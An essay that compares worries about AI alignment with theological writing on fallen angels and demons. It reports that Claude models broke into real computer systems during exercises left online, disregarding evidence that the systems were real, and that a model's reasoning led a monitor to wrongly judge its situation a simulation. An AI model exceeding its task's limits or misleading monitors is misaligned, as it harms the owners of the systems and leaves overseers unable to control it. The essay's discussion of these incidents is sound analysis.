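Angels answer to a ruler whom nobody can deceive, and the loyal ones can no longer fall. AI makers have neither assurance. Anthropic admits that its pre-release checks did not warn it of misconduct it later found in its models. One kind of monitor would also have missed the worst incident, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to conclude that the model was in a simulation and could do no real harm.

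Overseers of AI do have some advantages. Aquinas thought that angels could not see into a person's will, but engineers can look inside a model, run it again from the same point, retrain it or shut it down. So far, they have learned only a little from looking inside. Anthropic found weak signs that its worst-behaved model's writing did not always match its internal state.

The weakness of an artificial mind's makers is a more serious problem than their ignorance. God knew everything, and some angels still fell. In 1 Enoch, the master of the flock knows in advance that the shepherds will kill too many sheep. However, no rebel could defeat God. Milton's Satan gives up attacking heaven because it is too strong, but an artificial mind that had become more capable than its makers might not have to give up.

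There is also no obvious way to confirm a machine in good. When engineers stop training a model, its dispositions stay much as they are, whether good or bad. Aquinas likewise thought that the demons' wills were fixed in evil. Even if engineers could give a machine the religious devotion that Drexel wants, they could check for it only in the situations they had thought to test.

### Recklessness and pride

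In 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude models had broken into real computer systems during security exercises that had mistakenly been left connected to the internet. The models tended to disregard or misread evidence that the systems were real, and pursued their assigned tasks recklessly. Anthropic found no goals beyond those tasks and no attempt to evade oversight, but its assessment did not cover a separate incident that British government testers had reported.

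These models did what they had been told to do but went much too far, whereas the devil refused direction. They were more like the seventy shepherds, who exceeded the limits of their task. They also resembled Aquinas's carpenter, who cuts without looking at his ruler, so a failure can have the structure of the angels' sin without their pride. The models were also mistaken about facts, as Aquinas's devil need not have been.

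Another incident bears on Augustine's two identical men, whose different choices he traced to their wills alone. One of Anthropic's models stopped its attack when it recognised that its target was real, but it usually carried on when the company reran it from points in the same episode. Language models normally choose their words partly at random, so chance could explain the difference without any act of will. This shows that identical beings can act differently without free will, though not that people or angels choose by chance.

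Jagannathan, writing in Public Discourse, blamed the trouble with AI on a largely unregulated industry, not on "some hypothesized difficulty" of alignment. The incidents partly support him, since Anthropic believes they would not have happened if people had kept the exercises off the internet as intended. But the company also concluded that the models themselves had behaved badly, so the difficulty is no longer hypothetical.

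### Demons and the imagination

Although Jagannathan denies that language models have minds, he thinks demons help explain what the models do to people. His later essay, which Anglican Ink reprinted in September 2025, describes two ways Aquinas thought a spirit could make itself present. It can shape matter into a body that anyone could see, or it can act on one person's imagination to produce a private vision. A demon can also move someone's limbs, but Jagannathan finds the deception of the imagination more disturbing. People who act on a false vision still choose what they do, but somebody else has manipulated the choice, so the act seems "both ours and not-ours".

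He sees a similar loss of agency in people who learn about the world mainly through screens. He says using Google search increasingly feels like shovelling AI-written rubbish out of the way. If he knew AI had produced most of his students' assignments, he might give in and let a machine mark them. According to Anglican Ink, he blames a "faux-intelligence" assembled from other people's badly digested thoughts, rather than hostile spirits. He also objects to Friend, a $129 wearable device that people can talk to instead of a person, because he thinks people pursue knowledge and truth together.

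The comparison fits Aquinas's demons in one important way, since they can influence a choice but not force it. It fits less well on motive. Demons want to ruin their victims, but Jagannathan does not think a language model wants anything, so he blames the companies, which he accuses of a money-grab. His remark that there is little evidence of benefit is harder to defend now that AI systems have solved famous mathematical problems, but those results do not address his complaint about manipulation.

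### What a religious ancestry proves

Some people dismiss warnings about superintelligence as religion in disguise. In *Untangling Religion From Our AI Debates*, Thomas Moynihan, a historian of ideas at the University of Cambridge, agrees that these fears have religious ancestors, but he finds the closest one in ideas about God, not angels. Late medieval theologians such as William of Ockham distinguished between what God has chosen to do and everything God could do. Moynihan thinks this resembles the modern distinction between a superintelligence that is aligned with human interests and one that is not.

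Moynihan turns to a German debate about the idea of progress to explain why this ancestry is not a refutation. Karl Löwith argued in 1949 that progress was only the Christian expectation of the end of history in secular form, and therefore had no legitimacy of its own. Hans Blumenberg replied in 1964 that progress was a new idea that had taken over a role Christianity had left empty, and that people expected too much of it because religion had taught them to want complete answers. Moynihan concludes that religious echoes in talk about AI are a reason to watch for distorted thinking, but that the risks may be entirely real.

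He also distinguishes human extinction from the religious idea of an apocalypse, in which good finally triumphs and history turns out to have had a meaning. After extinction, the universe would continue without anyone in it who cared about good and evil. So people who fear extinction are not merely repeating an old belief about the end of the world.

Theologians who wrote about rebellious angels described one way a superior mind might go wrong, but this precedent is not evidence that a machine will go wrong that way.

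Moynihan thinks the religious inheritance is most misleading when people expect aligned AI to bring history to a perfect conclusion. He would not want engineers to permanently lock an artificial mind into the values people hold now, because people have always revised their values and have often been right to. Angels confirmed in good do not need to change their minds, since they see goodness itself, but a machine that could never depart from its makers' values would also keep their mistakes.
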